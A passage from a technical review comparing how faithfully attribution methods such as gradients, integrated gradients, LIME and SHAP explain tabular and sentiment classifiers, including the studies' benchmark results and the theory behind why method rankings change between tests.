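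The gap on recidivism is wider when k is limited to the top one to three features. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and LIME then each score 0.149, SHAP scores 0.122 and random attributions score 0.092. Averaging over every k narrows the gaps, because every method gets the same PGI once noise is added to all six features.

Kroeger and colleagues also checked how often each method's top feature was the one with the largest coefficient in a logistic regression. Plain gradients matched every time. SHAP matched in 21 of 100 rows on recidivism, 27 on credit-card default and only 2 on Adult, compared with 13, 7 and 6 for random scores.

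These results are not an independent check on OpenXAI, because four of the five authors had also worked on that benchmark and the study used its measures and most of its default settings. The study does add evidence that the pattern also holds for deeper networks and for the credit-card data, which OpenXAI does not include.

### Removing features and retraining

In May 2026, Katakam published a comparison on the Adult and credit-card default datasets, using networks with four hidden layers and a version of ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. Katakam averaged the size of each feature's scores over the training rows to get one ranking for the whole dataset, then replaced the top 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of features with their training averages in every row. Because every row loses the same features rather than its own top features, the test assesses which features matter across the dataset,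 not for an individual applicant.

Katakam reports the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, where lower is better. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average accuracy along the curve, which is easier to interpret.

| Method | Adult: average accuracy | Credit-card default: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 81.5% | 77.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 78.8% | 76.3% |
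| Gradient × input | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| LIME | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| SHAP | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| AGOP-IxG | 80.1% | 75.7% |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is a version of gradient × input that keeps only the directions in which the model's gradients are consistently large across the training data.

Integrated gradients included the multiplication here, so it measured contributions. It came first on Adult and next to last on credit-card default, where LIME and SHAP were ahead. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, since the areas under the curves differ by at most 0.010 on each dataset. That is reasonable for Adult. On credit-card default, the differences are small relative to total accuracy, but less so relative to the accuracy lost when top features are removed. Removing LIME's top features lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average, and removing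 those of gradient × input lowered it by 0.7, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points over four runs.

There are two reasons to be cautious about even that difference. First, about 78% of the card holders in this dataset did not default, so a model that always predicted "no default" would be slightly more accurate than the original network. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information the new networks lost. Second, Katakam did not include a random ranking, so we can't tell how much better than chance any of the methods was.

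On Adult, removing the first 5–10% of features raised accuracy to about 82% for every method except LIME. One-hot encoding had turned Adult into 104 columns, many of which overlap, and Katakam suggests that the new networks used related columns in place of the removed ones.

The comparison did not include plain gradients, so it cannot confirm or refute their lead in OpenXAI. Comparisons between the two credit-card studies also call for caution. Katakam cites the same public dataset as Kroeger and colleagues, but their networks differ in accuracy by 11 points, so the researchers must have prepared or divided the data differently.

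### Artificial tables with known answers

Katakam also tested LIME and SHAP on the 20-feature artificial datasets from the comparison of integrated gradients with gradient × input. In the first dataset, the class depended on a weighted sum of five features. In the second, it depended on five features through squares, sines and a product. In the third, it depended mainly on products of pairs of features. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the known answer.

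| Rule behind the data | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | AGOP-IxG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Squares, sines and a product | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Products of pairs | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

LIME did better than SHAP on the first table, which used the simple rule, and much worse on the other two. Katakam expected LIME to do well on the first table because LIME fits a linear model. On the third table, 63% of LIME's total score went to features that had no influence, compared with 50% of SHAP's.

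Some of these errors may come from the networks rather than the explanations. Katakam added random noise to the labels, and on the two harder tables the networks fitted every training example, so they learned some of the noise as well as the rule. Katakam left out misclassified test rows, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Because all the methods explained the same networks, the learned noise is unlikely to account for all of LIME's fall from first to last among the three established methods.

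### LIME and SHAP on other tables

Pereira and colleagues, also in May 2026, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. They used 32 datasets from TabArena, a curated benchmark for machine learning on tables. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost boosted-tree model. Where possible, they then explained five rows per class that all three models classified correctly and five that all three got wrong.

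Pereira and colleagues did not break down their results by dataset, so the results are evidence about tabular data in general, not credit or income data specifically. They sorted the models into ten groups by F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. The next table gives the lowest and highest group averages for correctly classified rows.

| Test | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
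|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (low is good) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |

On the faithfulness estimate, which compares a method's feature scores with the changes in prediction when features are altered, KernelSHAP beat LIME in all ten groups of models. On misclassified rows, it beat LIME in nine. The exception was the most accurate group, where LIME scored 0.50 and KernelSHAP 0.21. Feature ablation's high scores are weak evidence of its faithfulness, because the method and the test do almost the same thing.

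Selectivity measures how quickly the prediction falls as the top-ranked features are removed. The three methods were almost equal on this test, though LIME was slightly better than KernelSHAP in eight of the ten groups of correctly classified rows. The study therefore found a clear winner with another test of faithfulness but practically none with selectivity, on the same explanations.

Pereira and colleagues may also have put LIME at a disadvantage by giving it a kernel width of 0.1, so that only altered copies very close to the original row had much weight. They suspect that this made LIME's scores erratic, and they limit their conclusion that LIME is unreliable to the settings they tested. Both LIME and KernelSHAP used only 200 altered copies per row, although the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776.

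A smaller study also favours SHAP, but only if its results are read differently from how the paper reads them. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on 253 records about food security in Madagascar. The models used 83 features to predict one of four levels of malnutrition. The team explained 30 test rows, replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, and calculated

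fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top features)| / |f(x)|.

They take a fidelity near 1 to mean that the top features matter to the model, but the formula implies the opposite, because fidelity is 1 when removing those features doesn't change the prediction. The published values fit the formula, since they generally fall as more features are removed. Subtracting each value from 1 gives the relative change in the prediction, where larger is better.

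| Model | Change after removing SHAP's top three features | Change after removing LIME's top three features |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 14.2% | 12.5% |
| XGBoost | 38.0% | 37.8% |
| Neural network | 16.1% | 1.6% |

SHAP is slightly ahead on the random forest, level on XGBoost and far ahead on the neural network. The paper, however, wrongly counts LIME's result on the neural network in its favor, as a sign that its top three features are important. The same mistake affects the paper's Trust Score, which averages fidelity and stability. On the neural network, LIME scores 0.812 and SHAP 0.729, so LIME benefits from picking features that hardly affected the prediction.

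The XGBoost prediction changed by 38% whether the team removed three features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to an overconfident model and conclude that the test cannot separate good explanations from bad ones. But the same numbers would appear if the model relied on only a few features and both methods had found them. Testing a random ranking would have helped to decide between these interpretations. The study also used only 30 test rows from one small dataset, so it is a weak basis for choosing a method for credit or recidivism models.

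### An explainer trained on faithfulness measures

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained a neural network to produce explanations. They explained many inputs with several existing methods, then discarded near-duplicate explanations and any that scored poorly on ten faithfulness measures. They trained the network to imitate the rest. They also trained it to make the total score of a group of features match the change in the classifier's output when that group is removed.

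Across 12 tasks with images, text and tables, including one tabular health dataset, DeepFaith scored highest overall on the same ten faithfulness measures. This shows that an explainer can learn to do well on these measures, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness in general, because the measures also helped select DeepFaith's training examples.

Guo and colleagues prove that one explanation can be the best possible on all ten measures if its total scores rank every group of features correctly. That condition can be impossible to meet. In the four-feature example from Shanklin and colleagues, removing feature 1 alone changes the output more than removing feature 3, and removing feature 2 changes it more than removing feature 4. Features 1 and 2 must therefore have a higher total score than features 3 and 4. But removing features 3 and 4 together changes the output by 19, while removing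 features 1 and 2 together changes it by only 14.

### Agreement and reversals

The most consistent finding is that plain gradients, integrated gradients without the multiplication, and LIME with Gaussian noise perform almost identically when the test uses small noise. For OpenXAI's neural networks, their PGI scores differ by no more than 0.003 on any of the five recidivism, credit and income datasets, so their order in a table matters little. Across both kinds of model on these datasets, SHAP's PGI is lower than that of plain gradients in eight of ten cases, equal in one and higher in one.

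The ranking of LIME and SHAP is much less consistent. LIME scores higher under small noise and on artificial data with a linear rule, while SHAP scores higher on artificial data with more complicated rules and on the faithfulness estimate. After retraining on credit-card data, they score nearly the same. The studies also configured LIME differently. Agarwal and colleagues sampled close to each row, Pereira and colleagues used a very narrow kernel, and Ralinirina and colleagues kept the default settings, which sort values into bins.

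Plain gradients score best on recidivism, credit and income data, but on narrower evidence than the other methods. Their lead comes from two studies with overlapping authors, and from tests that compare explanations with a model's slopes or with its response to small input changes. Katakam, Pereira and colleagues, and Ralinirina and colleagues did not test plain gradients.

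## Which methods score best on sentiment data?

No method consistently scores best on sentiment data. Kroeger and colleagues found that LIME scored far higher than integrated gradients at explaining a small classifier that read single review sentences. Gradient-based methods did better in several comparisons with larger models or whole reviews, but the most detailed of those comparisons used far too few altered texts for LIME.

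### Deleting the top words of a sentence

For the text half of their study, Kroeger and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, on sentences from Yelp, IMDb and Amazon reviews. The standard version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, has 12 layers. The one-layer transformer correctly labelled 71.25% of the sentences from Yelp, 76.25% from IMDb and 72.5% from Amazon.

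The team explained 100 test sentences per dataset. For PGI, where higher is better, they deleted the top-ranked one, two and three words and averaged the results. For PGU, where lower is better, they kept only those words.

| Method | Yelp PGI | IMDb PGI | Amazon PGI | Yelp PGU | IMDb PGU | Amazon PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 1,000 altered sentences | 0.382 | 0.486 | 0.429 | 0.239 | 0.163 | 0.181 |
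| LIME, 16 altered sentences | 0.380 | 0.359 | 0.396 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.291 | 0.217 | 0.263 | 0.346 | 0.394 | 0.358 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.291 | 0.186 | 0.240 | 0.355 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| Gradient × input | 0.280 | 0.229 | 0.327 | 0.331 | 0.373 | 0.272 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.301 | 0.208 | 0.297 | 0.305 | 0.367 | 0.265 |
| Random scores | 0.271 | 0.291 | 0.304 | 0.251 | 0.284 | 0.281 |

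DeepLIFT compares each network unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, then passes the differences back to the words.

LIME had the highest PGI on all three datasets. Deleting its top words from an IMDb sentence changed the predicted probability by 49 percentage points on average, compared with 22 points for integrated gradients and 29 for random words. The standard errors are about 4 points, so LIME's lead over integrated gradients is very clear on IMDb and fairly clear on Amazon, but could be due to chance on Yelp. LIME had a higher PGI than every gradient-based method even when it used only 16 altered sentences.

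Integrated gradients had a worse PGU than random scores on all three datasets, and a worse PGI on two. Many of these gaps are small compared with their standard errors, but most are in the same direction. The six methods that the team class as gradient-based had a worse PGU than random scores in 16 of 18 cases.

A method whose scores were pure noise would match the random ranking on average, so a result consistently worse than random suggests a systematic fault, such as a wrong sign or high scores for words that the classifier hardly uses. Too few steps are an unlikely cause, because integrated gradients used 500 here, ten times Captum's default.

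Layer activation, one of the six methods, scores a word using the numbers in its embedding and doesn't use the model's output. Its PGI on IMDb was 0.140, less than half the random score. Adding up the numbers in an embedding seems to favour words that matter little to this classifier. Methods that multiply gradients by the embedding before adding up may share some of that bias.

The classifier may also be part of the problem. Deleting one to three random words moved its predictions by 27 to 30 points on average, while keeping only one to three moved them by 25 to 28 points. Unless most of the sentences had only four or five words, a stable classifier's predictions should change much less when two words are deleted than when nearly all of them are. A deletion test on an unstable classifier partly measures how well a method predicts erratic changes, and LIME fits its scores to those changes.

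The text comparison leaves out plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which the same team tested on tabular data, so it can't show whether plain gradients lose their lead on text. GradientSHAP is a different algorithm from KernelSHAP, and it used only five samples per explanation.

The team also asked GPT-4 to pick the important words after showing it 16 altered versions of the sentence and the resulting changes in the prediction. With the simpler of two prompts, its PGI was 0.300 on Yelp, 0.332 on IMDb and 0.409 on Amazon, higher than integrated gradients on all three. The features in the tabular tests were labeled with letters, but here GPT-4 was given the actual words. It may have picked a word like "terrible" because the word is obviously negative, without inferring much about this classifier. Any list of obvious sentiment words may therefore score well on sentiment data.

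### Earlier comparisons on larger models

An earlier, broader study, *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), compared gradient-based methods with LIME and with methods that remove parts of the input. Gradient-based explanations performed best across tasks and across the three kinds of neural network tested, which included BERT.

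Two of their three tasks were about sentiment, one using tweets and the other film reviews. The third was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. To test faithfulness, the team masked the top 10% of tokens, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measured how far the model's performance on the test set fell. The first step masks two tokens of an average tweet and 83 of an average film review, so for long reviews this test is very different from deleting at most three words.

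However, the overall verdict in favour of gradients is based on five properties, only one of which is faithfulness, so a method could come first overall without being the most faithful. Another property is agreement with the words that people marked as important, which measures plausibility. People marked about half the tokens in an average tweet, so even random highlighting would overlap a good deal with their choices. The other three are how well the scores indicate the model's confidence and two kinds of consistency between explanations.

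Bastings and colleagues used a planted-shortcut test, which avoids deletion by checking whether a method ranks inserted tokens at the top. They tested explanations of BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time, on SST-2, IMDb and a dataset of toxic comments. Both models were much better classifiers than the one-layer transformer. BERT labelled 93.1% of SST-2 sentences and 93.5% of IMDb reviews correctly, and the LSTM labelled 87.8% and 91.9%.

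The test results are also good evidence that the models used the planted tokens. On examples where only those tokens determined the label, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained without the shortcuts were 50% accurate, the same as guessing. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on the original test data by at most 0.6 points on average, so the models could still classify ordinary text.

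The test resembles a real problem. Earlier researchers had found that if a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDb largely ignore the rest. To discover this, a developer needs a method that ranks the rating as the most important part of the review.

Bastings and colleagues tested 16 versions of the gradient-based methods: six of plain gradients, two of gradient × input and eight of integrated gradients. The versions differed in how they combined slopes into a word score, their baseline and number of steps, and whether they explained the logit or the probability. They also tested LIME, but not SHAP. Some of the most popular versions did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT.

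These differences also appear in ordinary sentences. In one SST-2 example, researchers used four methods to explain the same BERT prediction. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, integrated gradients gave it a middling score, and LIME and gradient × input both gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain names with good reviews could find evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method. Part of the disagreement arises because a norm removes the sign, which shows whether a token counts for or against the prediction.

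The researchers recommend using their test to choose a method for the kind of shortcut a developer expects. This is sensible for shortcuts of one or two tokens, but the sentiment of a real review usually depends on many words, some positive and some negative.

### DeepFaith on whole reviews

Gradient-based methods also scored better than LIME in newer work, though the test conditions were very unfair to LIME. Guo and colleagues compared DeepFaith, their trained explainer, with eight established methods on full IMDb reviews, using an LSTM and a transformer as the classifiers. They ranked the nine methods on each of ten faithfulness measures and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith came first, with an average rank of 2.3 for the LSTM and 2.1 for the transformer.

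The table shows six of the established methods. Occlusion removes one token at a time and records the change in output. Deletion is the average predicted probability as the top-ranked tokens are removed in steps, and insertion is the average as they are added to an empty input.

| Method | LSTM: average rank | LSTM: deletion (low is good) | LSTM: insertion (high is good) | Transformer: average rank | Transformer: deletion | Transformer: insertion |
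|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 0.167 | 0.832 | 5.6 | 0.307 | 0.766 |
| GradientSHAP | 4.4 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 4.0 | 0.210 | 0.760 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 0.169 | 0.832 | 3.6 | 0.210 | 0.760 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.0 | 0.508 | 0.913 | 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.819 |
| Plain gradients | 5.2 | 0.255 | 0.835 | 5.9 | 0.363 | 0.770 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 0.551 | 0.890 | 6.8 | 0.638 | 0.817 |

Among the established methods, integrated gradients scored best on the LSTM. On the transformer, it was level with KernelSHAP and slightly ahead of plain gradients. LIME came last on both networks. In the deletion test, removing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the LSTM's average probability to 0.167, compared with 0.551 for LIME.

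But LIME and KernelSHAP had only ten altered texts per explanation, for reviews of up to 500 tokens with the LSTM and 200 with the transformer. Ten outputs can't determine hundreds of separate word scores, so most of those scores must have been close to arbitrary. By comparison, Kroeger and colleagues gave LIME at least 16 altered texts to explain single sentences.

LIME did better on a dataset of news articles, which the classifiers sort by topic, with maximum lengths of 300 and 128 tokens. Its average ranks were 4.6 and 4.5, ahead of integrated gradients at 4.9 and 5.9. The change of task could have caused this improvement, but it would also be expected if LIME did worse on long reviews because it had too few samples.

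KernelSHAP had the highest insertion score on both networks, even above DeepFaith, although its deletion scores were among the worst. A method that finds the most important words should do well on both tests. The reviews may contain so many sentiment words that inserting almost any selection of words restores the prediction. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, which would have shown how well a method can score on insertion without identifying the important words.

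The average ranks also count similar evidence several times. Four of the ten measures remove the top-ranked tokens first and record how the prediction changes, so a method that does well on one of them tends to do well on all four. This overlap improved integrated gradients' average rank and worsened LIME's.

Small differences in rank mean little. Occlusion and feature ablation appear to do the same thing in this study, since both remove one token at a time, yet their average ranks differ by 1.8 on the LSTM and 1.5 on the transformer. Software details probably explain these differences, and could equally explain the gap between KernelSHAP and plain gradients.

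No established method was good at predicting the effect of removing random groups of ten tokens, either. The highest score on this test, called faithfulness correlation, was 0.201 out of a possible 1, for integrated gradients on the LSTM. Plain gradients scored 0.093 and LIME 0.020. On the transformer, integrated gradients fell to 0.061, while occlusion and GradientSHAP scored about 0.12. The methods were much better at finding some influential words than at estimating how much each group of words contributed.

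### EvalxNLP and other recent studies

Dhaini and colleagues tried their EvalxNLP toolkit on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model they had adapted to classify film reviews. They explained its predictions on the full Movie Reviews dataset, which contains 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and compared all four methods with gradient × input, DeepLIFT and two others.

DeepLIFT was the most faithful overall, especially on the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Integrated gradients gave the simplest explanations, concentrating the scores on few words. SHAP agreed best with the words people marked. The SHAP version tested hides groups of neighbouring tokens, so this result is only weak evidence about KernelSHAP or GradientSHAP.

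A reader who judged the explanations by eye would probably have preferred SHAP, although DeepLIFT was more faithful by these measures. DeepLIFT's lead on the soft measures is weaker evidence than a lead on ordinary deletion would be, because soft results depend on how the software rescales each method's scores.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of the four methods on text. The team applied plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and two variants to four BERT-type models and GPT-2, and measured faithfulness with both ordinary and soft deletion. The models had 14 million to 355 million parameters.

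This study tested gender identification, stereotype detection, and recidivism prediction from COMPAS rows written out as text, so it doesn't settle which method is best on sentiment. It analyzes gaps in faithfulness between sentences about men and women, not which method is most faithful overall. A method with a small gap could be equally good for both groups or equally bad.

The most recent comparison, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, April 2026), is only qualitative. It examines explanations of predictions on SST-2 by DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Integrated gradients consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while KernelSHAP's scores were noisier and changed with the background data.

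Kancharla rates integrated gradients as highly faithful, but bases that rating on whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The observation that KernelSHAP's results varied between runs is more useful, because it doesn't depend on knowing which words should matter.

### Is the weakness of gradient methods general?

The below-random scores for integrated gradients are probably specific to the one-layer transformer and the way the study computed word scores. Results on full IMDb reviews suggest that the method can beat a random ranking on text. Half of a long review usually still conveys its sentiment, so an uninformative ranking should leave the predicted probability fairly high for much of the deletion test. With integrated gradients, the probability fell to an average of 0.167 on the LSTM and 0.307 on the transformer.

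Plain gradients also did much better than LIME on that test, with averages of 0.255 and 0.363. LIME had too few samples for a fair comparison, but the gradients' result is still evidence that they found influential words. Gradient-based methods also did well in the study by Atanasova and colleagues, which supports the same conclusion.

A method's ranking can change a lot between studies. DeepLIFT, for example, had the best overall faithfulness in EvalxNLP but came seventh and eighth out of nine on the IMDb reviews in DeepFaith. On the short Yelp, IMDb and Amazon sentences, its PGI was above random once and below random twice. The models, texts, measures and software settings all differed, so no single result reliably predicts how DeepLIFT will do on a new classifier.

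LIME's lead on short sentences is harder to dismiss. The 1,000 altered versions were plenty for sentences of that length, and LIME estimates the effect of deleting words, which is what the test measures. It could well keep that lead on a better classifier. But it may lose it on long reviews unless the user runs many more queries, and a lead on a deletion test doesn't mean LIME would also be best at finding a planted shortcut.

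EvalxNLP comes closest to a fair comparison because it ran all four methods on the same adapted language model and a complete sentiment dataset. DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, came first on faithfulness, which is evidence that gradient-based methods are not generally weak on text. The result is weaker evidence about plain and integrated gradients, since neither came first.

All of these models are small by current standards. The largest has 355 million parameters and did not classify sentiment, so the rankings may not carry over to sentiment classifiers built on today's larger language models. For classifiers of the size tested, the evidence supports using LIME with enough samples to predict the effect of deleting words from a short sentence, but it is not a reason to rule out gradients for text in general.

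## Why does the ranking of methods change from test to test?

A method tends to score well when the test changes the input the same way the method does. Plain gradients and LIME with Gaussian noise estimate how the classifier's output changes when feature values change slightly, so they do well when the test adds a little noise. SHAP and the text version of LIME estimate how the output changes when features are removed, so they should do well when the test removes features. This explains most of the results on tabular data and LIME's lead on short review sentences, but some results don't fit.

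### Eight methods as one procedure

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight attribution methods can all be seen as approximating the classifier near one input by a linear model, whose coefficients are the scores. They call this local function approximation. Each method picks the linear model g that minimises the average of

ℓ(f, g, x, ξ),

where f is the classifier, x is the input and ξ is a random perturbation drawn from the method's neighbourhood. The loss ℓ measures how far f and g disagree on the perturbed input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

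| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with Gaussian noise | adds normally distributed noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds normally distributed noise | slopes |
| Plain gradients | adds noise that shrinks towards zero | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | scales the input by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | scales the input by a factor just below 1 | slopes |
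| LIME with features switched on or off | sets random features to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | sets random features to zero, with the Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | sets one feature to zero at a time | changes in output |

SmoothGrad can be seen as fitting a linear model to the classifier's slopes on many noisy copies of the input. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so the fit is the one list of slopes closest to all of the classifier's. With squared distances, that list is their average, which is the SmoothGrad score. For integrated gradients, the slope is measured per unit of the factor that scales the input from 0 to its actual value. Raising that factor from 0 to 1 moves each feature by its own value, so the method multiplies each feature's slope by that value.

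The function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat shows why the neighbourhood matters. At an input of 2, plain gradients fit a flat line at 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives an average slope of 0.5, which corresponds to a line from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If a tester adds a little noise to the input, the output doesn't change, as only the flat line predicts. If the tester instead sets the input to 0, the output falls by 1, as only the sloping line predicts.

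### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues prove that every explanation of this kind fails in some neighbourhood. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least as big as the largest error the best linear model makes over the whole range of inputs.

The proof uses the input, anywhere in the range, where the explanation's error is largest. It defines the new neighbourhood as the straight line from the original input to that one. The explanation's largest error in this neighbourhood is therefore its largest error over the whole range, which by definition is at least d for any linear model.

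In the example, the best line for inputs from 0 to 2 is 0.25 + 0.5x. Its largest error is 0.25, so d is 0.25. The flat line is exact near 2 but off by 1 at 0. The sloping line is exact at both ends but off by 0.5 in the middle.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood can stretch far from the input, and the theorem doesn't show that another method would do better there. It also implies nothing about linear classifiers, where d is zero. Yet the classifier in the credit example is linear, and the ranking of gradients and SHAP still changed with the test. Both methods described the classifier perfectly, but gradients gave its slopes and SHAP gave the features' contributions. A ranking can therefore reverse because the classifier behaves differently in different neighbourhoods, or because the scores measure different quantities.

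### Model recovery

Han and colleagues propose a sanity check, called model recovery, for choosing among methods. If the classifier is linear, the explanation should return its weights. On continuous data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME with Gaussian noise pass. Integrated gradients, gradient × input, KernelSHAP, occlusion and LIME that switches features on and off fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

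This check favours slopes by design. A weight times a value correctly measures a feature's contribution, and dividing by the value recovers the weight unless the value is zero. Han and colleagues themselves show that integrated gradients would pass after a small change to the loss that amounts to dropping the multiplication by the input.

Switching features on and off has a more serious weakness on continuous data, because it tests only two values of each feature. If the output is sin(wx) and wx is a multiple of π at the applicant's value, the output is zero both there and at x = 0. Switching the feature off then changes nothing, although the output rises and falls in between. Han and colleagues recommend noise-based methods for continuous data and on-off methods for features that are either present or absent. For features with several distinct values, such as a count of previous offences,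 they consider none of the eight methods suitable.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, object to judging an explanation by how well it approximates the classifier. Suppose a credit model gives a low score to everyone in one ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes. A linear model that uses only income could predict the credit model's outputs well and hide the bias. The risk is greatest if the linear model is fitted to a neighbourhood of realistic applicants. Adding noise to each column separately breaks the link between income and ethnicity, so the linear model has to use the ethnicity column.

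They instead require scores to be proportional to the change in output when a feature changes. They prove that, for smooth classifiers on continuous data, any method that meets this requirement either matches the gradient or relies on a worse approximation. But the requirement is a definition of sensitivity, so it can't be used to decide whether a user should want slopes or contributions.

### Changing only the test

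Han and colleagues also ran the most direct experiment on why rankings change. They kept the explanations the same and changed only the test.

The experiments used two datasets with continuous features. The first, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 rows on countries' health and economies and is used to predict life expectancy. The second, HELOC, covers home equity credit lines. The models trained on each dataset were a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each. Captum's versions of seven explanation methods were applied to 100 random test rows, with 1,000 perturbations for each method that needs them.

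The team then either set the top-ranked features to zero or added Gaussian noise to them, and measured how far the prediction moved. They repeated both tests on the lowest-ranked features, where changes should move the prediction little if the explanation is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the team set features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise. They reported the same pattern for both datasets, all the models, and both top and bottom features, but plotted the results as curves instead of giving scores.

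The pattern probably has more to do with the two kinds of score than with the classifiers' nonlinearity. It also appears for the linear models, to which the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply, and the neural networks were hardly more accurate than the linear models (75% against 74% on HELOC). The explanations themselves also fell into two clusters, with plain gradients and SmoothGrad in one and the remaining five methods in the other.

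In Han and colleagues' tests, LIME and integrated gradients are in the same group as SHAP, but in OpenXAI, which also includes HELOC, they are in the same group as plain gradients. The two studies ran these methods with different settings. Han and colleagues ran LIME with features switched on and off, and integrated gradients with the multiplication by the input. OpenXAI used Gaussian noise for LIME and left the multiplication out. If LIME were simply more faithful than SHAP, changing these settings should not have moved it from one group to the other.

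### Why gradients and LIME lead in OpenXAI

OpenXAI's two faithfulness tests, the comparison with coefficients and the small-noise test, both measure sensitivity, so the ranking depends mostly on which methods return slopes.

| Method | Setting in OpenXAI | What its scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | signs kept | slope at the input |
| SmoothGrad | noise of 0.1 | average slope around the input |
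| LIME | noise of 0.1, no bins | average slope around the input |
| Integrated gradients | no multiplication by the input | average slope between baseline and input |
| Gradient × input | – | contribution, estimated from the slope at the input |
| SHAP | KernelSHAP with 500 samples | contribution |

The first four methods lead on most of the datasets. LIME and SmoothGrad have a further advantage because they compute their explanations from the same kind of noisy copies of continuous features that the test uses, and Agarwal and colleagues also set the standard deviation of the test noise to 0.1.

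With Gaussian noise, LIME's score for a feature is the covariance between the noisy feature and the output, divided by the noise variance σ². Agarwal and colleagues prove that LIME and SmoothGrad agree by using Stein's lemma, which states that this covariance equals σ² times the average slope when the noise is Gaussian. Dividing by σ² leaves the average slope, which is the SmoothGrad score.

The proof covers continuous features, with no bins, distance weights or limit on the number of features. The two scores match exactly only with unlimited samples. OpenXAI's LIME doesn't fully meet these conditions because some columns are discrete and the software weights the copies by distance. Still, the two methods' PGI scores never differ by more than 0.001 on OpenXAI's neural networks for the five recidivism, credit and income datasets.

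SHAP's result depends on its reference value. Agarwal and colleagues don't list one among their SHAP settings, but it was probably zero, which is also Captum's default for integrated gradients. For a linear model, SHAP with a reference of zero gives the same scores as gradient × input, but it would generally rank the features differently if the reference were the average applicant. In OpenXAI's logistic regressions, the PGI scores of SHAP and gradient × input differ by at most 0.001 on all five datasets.

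Gradient × input and SHAP also nearly match in the follow-up study by Kroeger and colleagues, which uses most of the same settings. Gradient × input ranked the feature with the largest coefficient first in 19 of 100 rows on recidivism, 27 on credit-card default and 2 on Adult. For SHAP the figures were 21, 27 and 2.

In OpenXAI's rescaled data, zero is the lowest value in every column, so a feature at its lowest value matches SHAP's reference and would get a score of zero, however steep its slope. Capital gains in the Adult data are a likely example. Most people have none, so the column would get a score of zero for them, but adding noise to it could still change their predicted income class a lot. This may be why SHAP did no better than random scores on the neural network trained on Adult. A different reference might have improved SHAP's result, but SHAP would still have measured each feature's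 contribution to the prediction.

Integrated gradients drops out of the leading group on OpenXAI's artificial dataset. On the neural network, its PGI is 0.102, compared with 0.116 for plain gradients and 0.109 for gradient × input. Different features matter in each of the dataset's clusters, so the line from the baseline to a row passes through regions where the slopes can differ from those near the row. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along that line, which makes it a poor guide to how small changes to the row affect the prediction.

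### Why deleting words favours LIME

The text version of LIME and the text test of Kroeger and colleagues both delete words. LIME's altered copies include some with one to three words missing, as in the test, and its default settings give the most weight to the copies with the fewest missing words.

Integrated gradients moves the embeddings of all the words together from the baseline to their actual values, so halfway along, every word is half present. It never tests a sentence with one word missing and the others intact. A plain gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, smaller than the distance between any two words. Potyka and colleagues likewise attribute the gradient's poor reputation on text to words changing in whole steps, rather than to the gradient itself.

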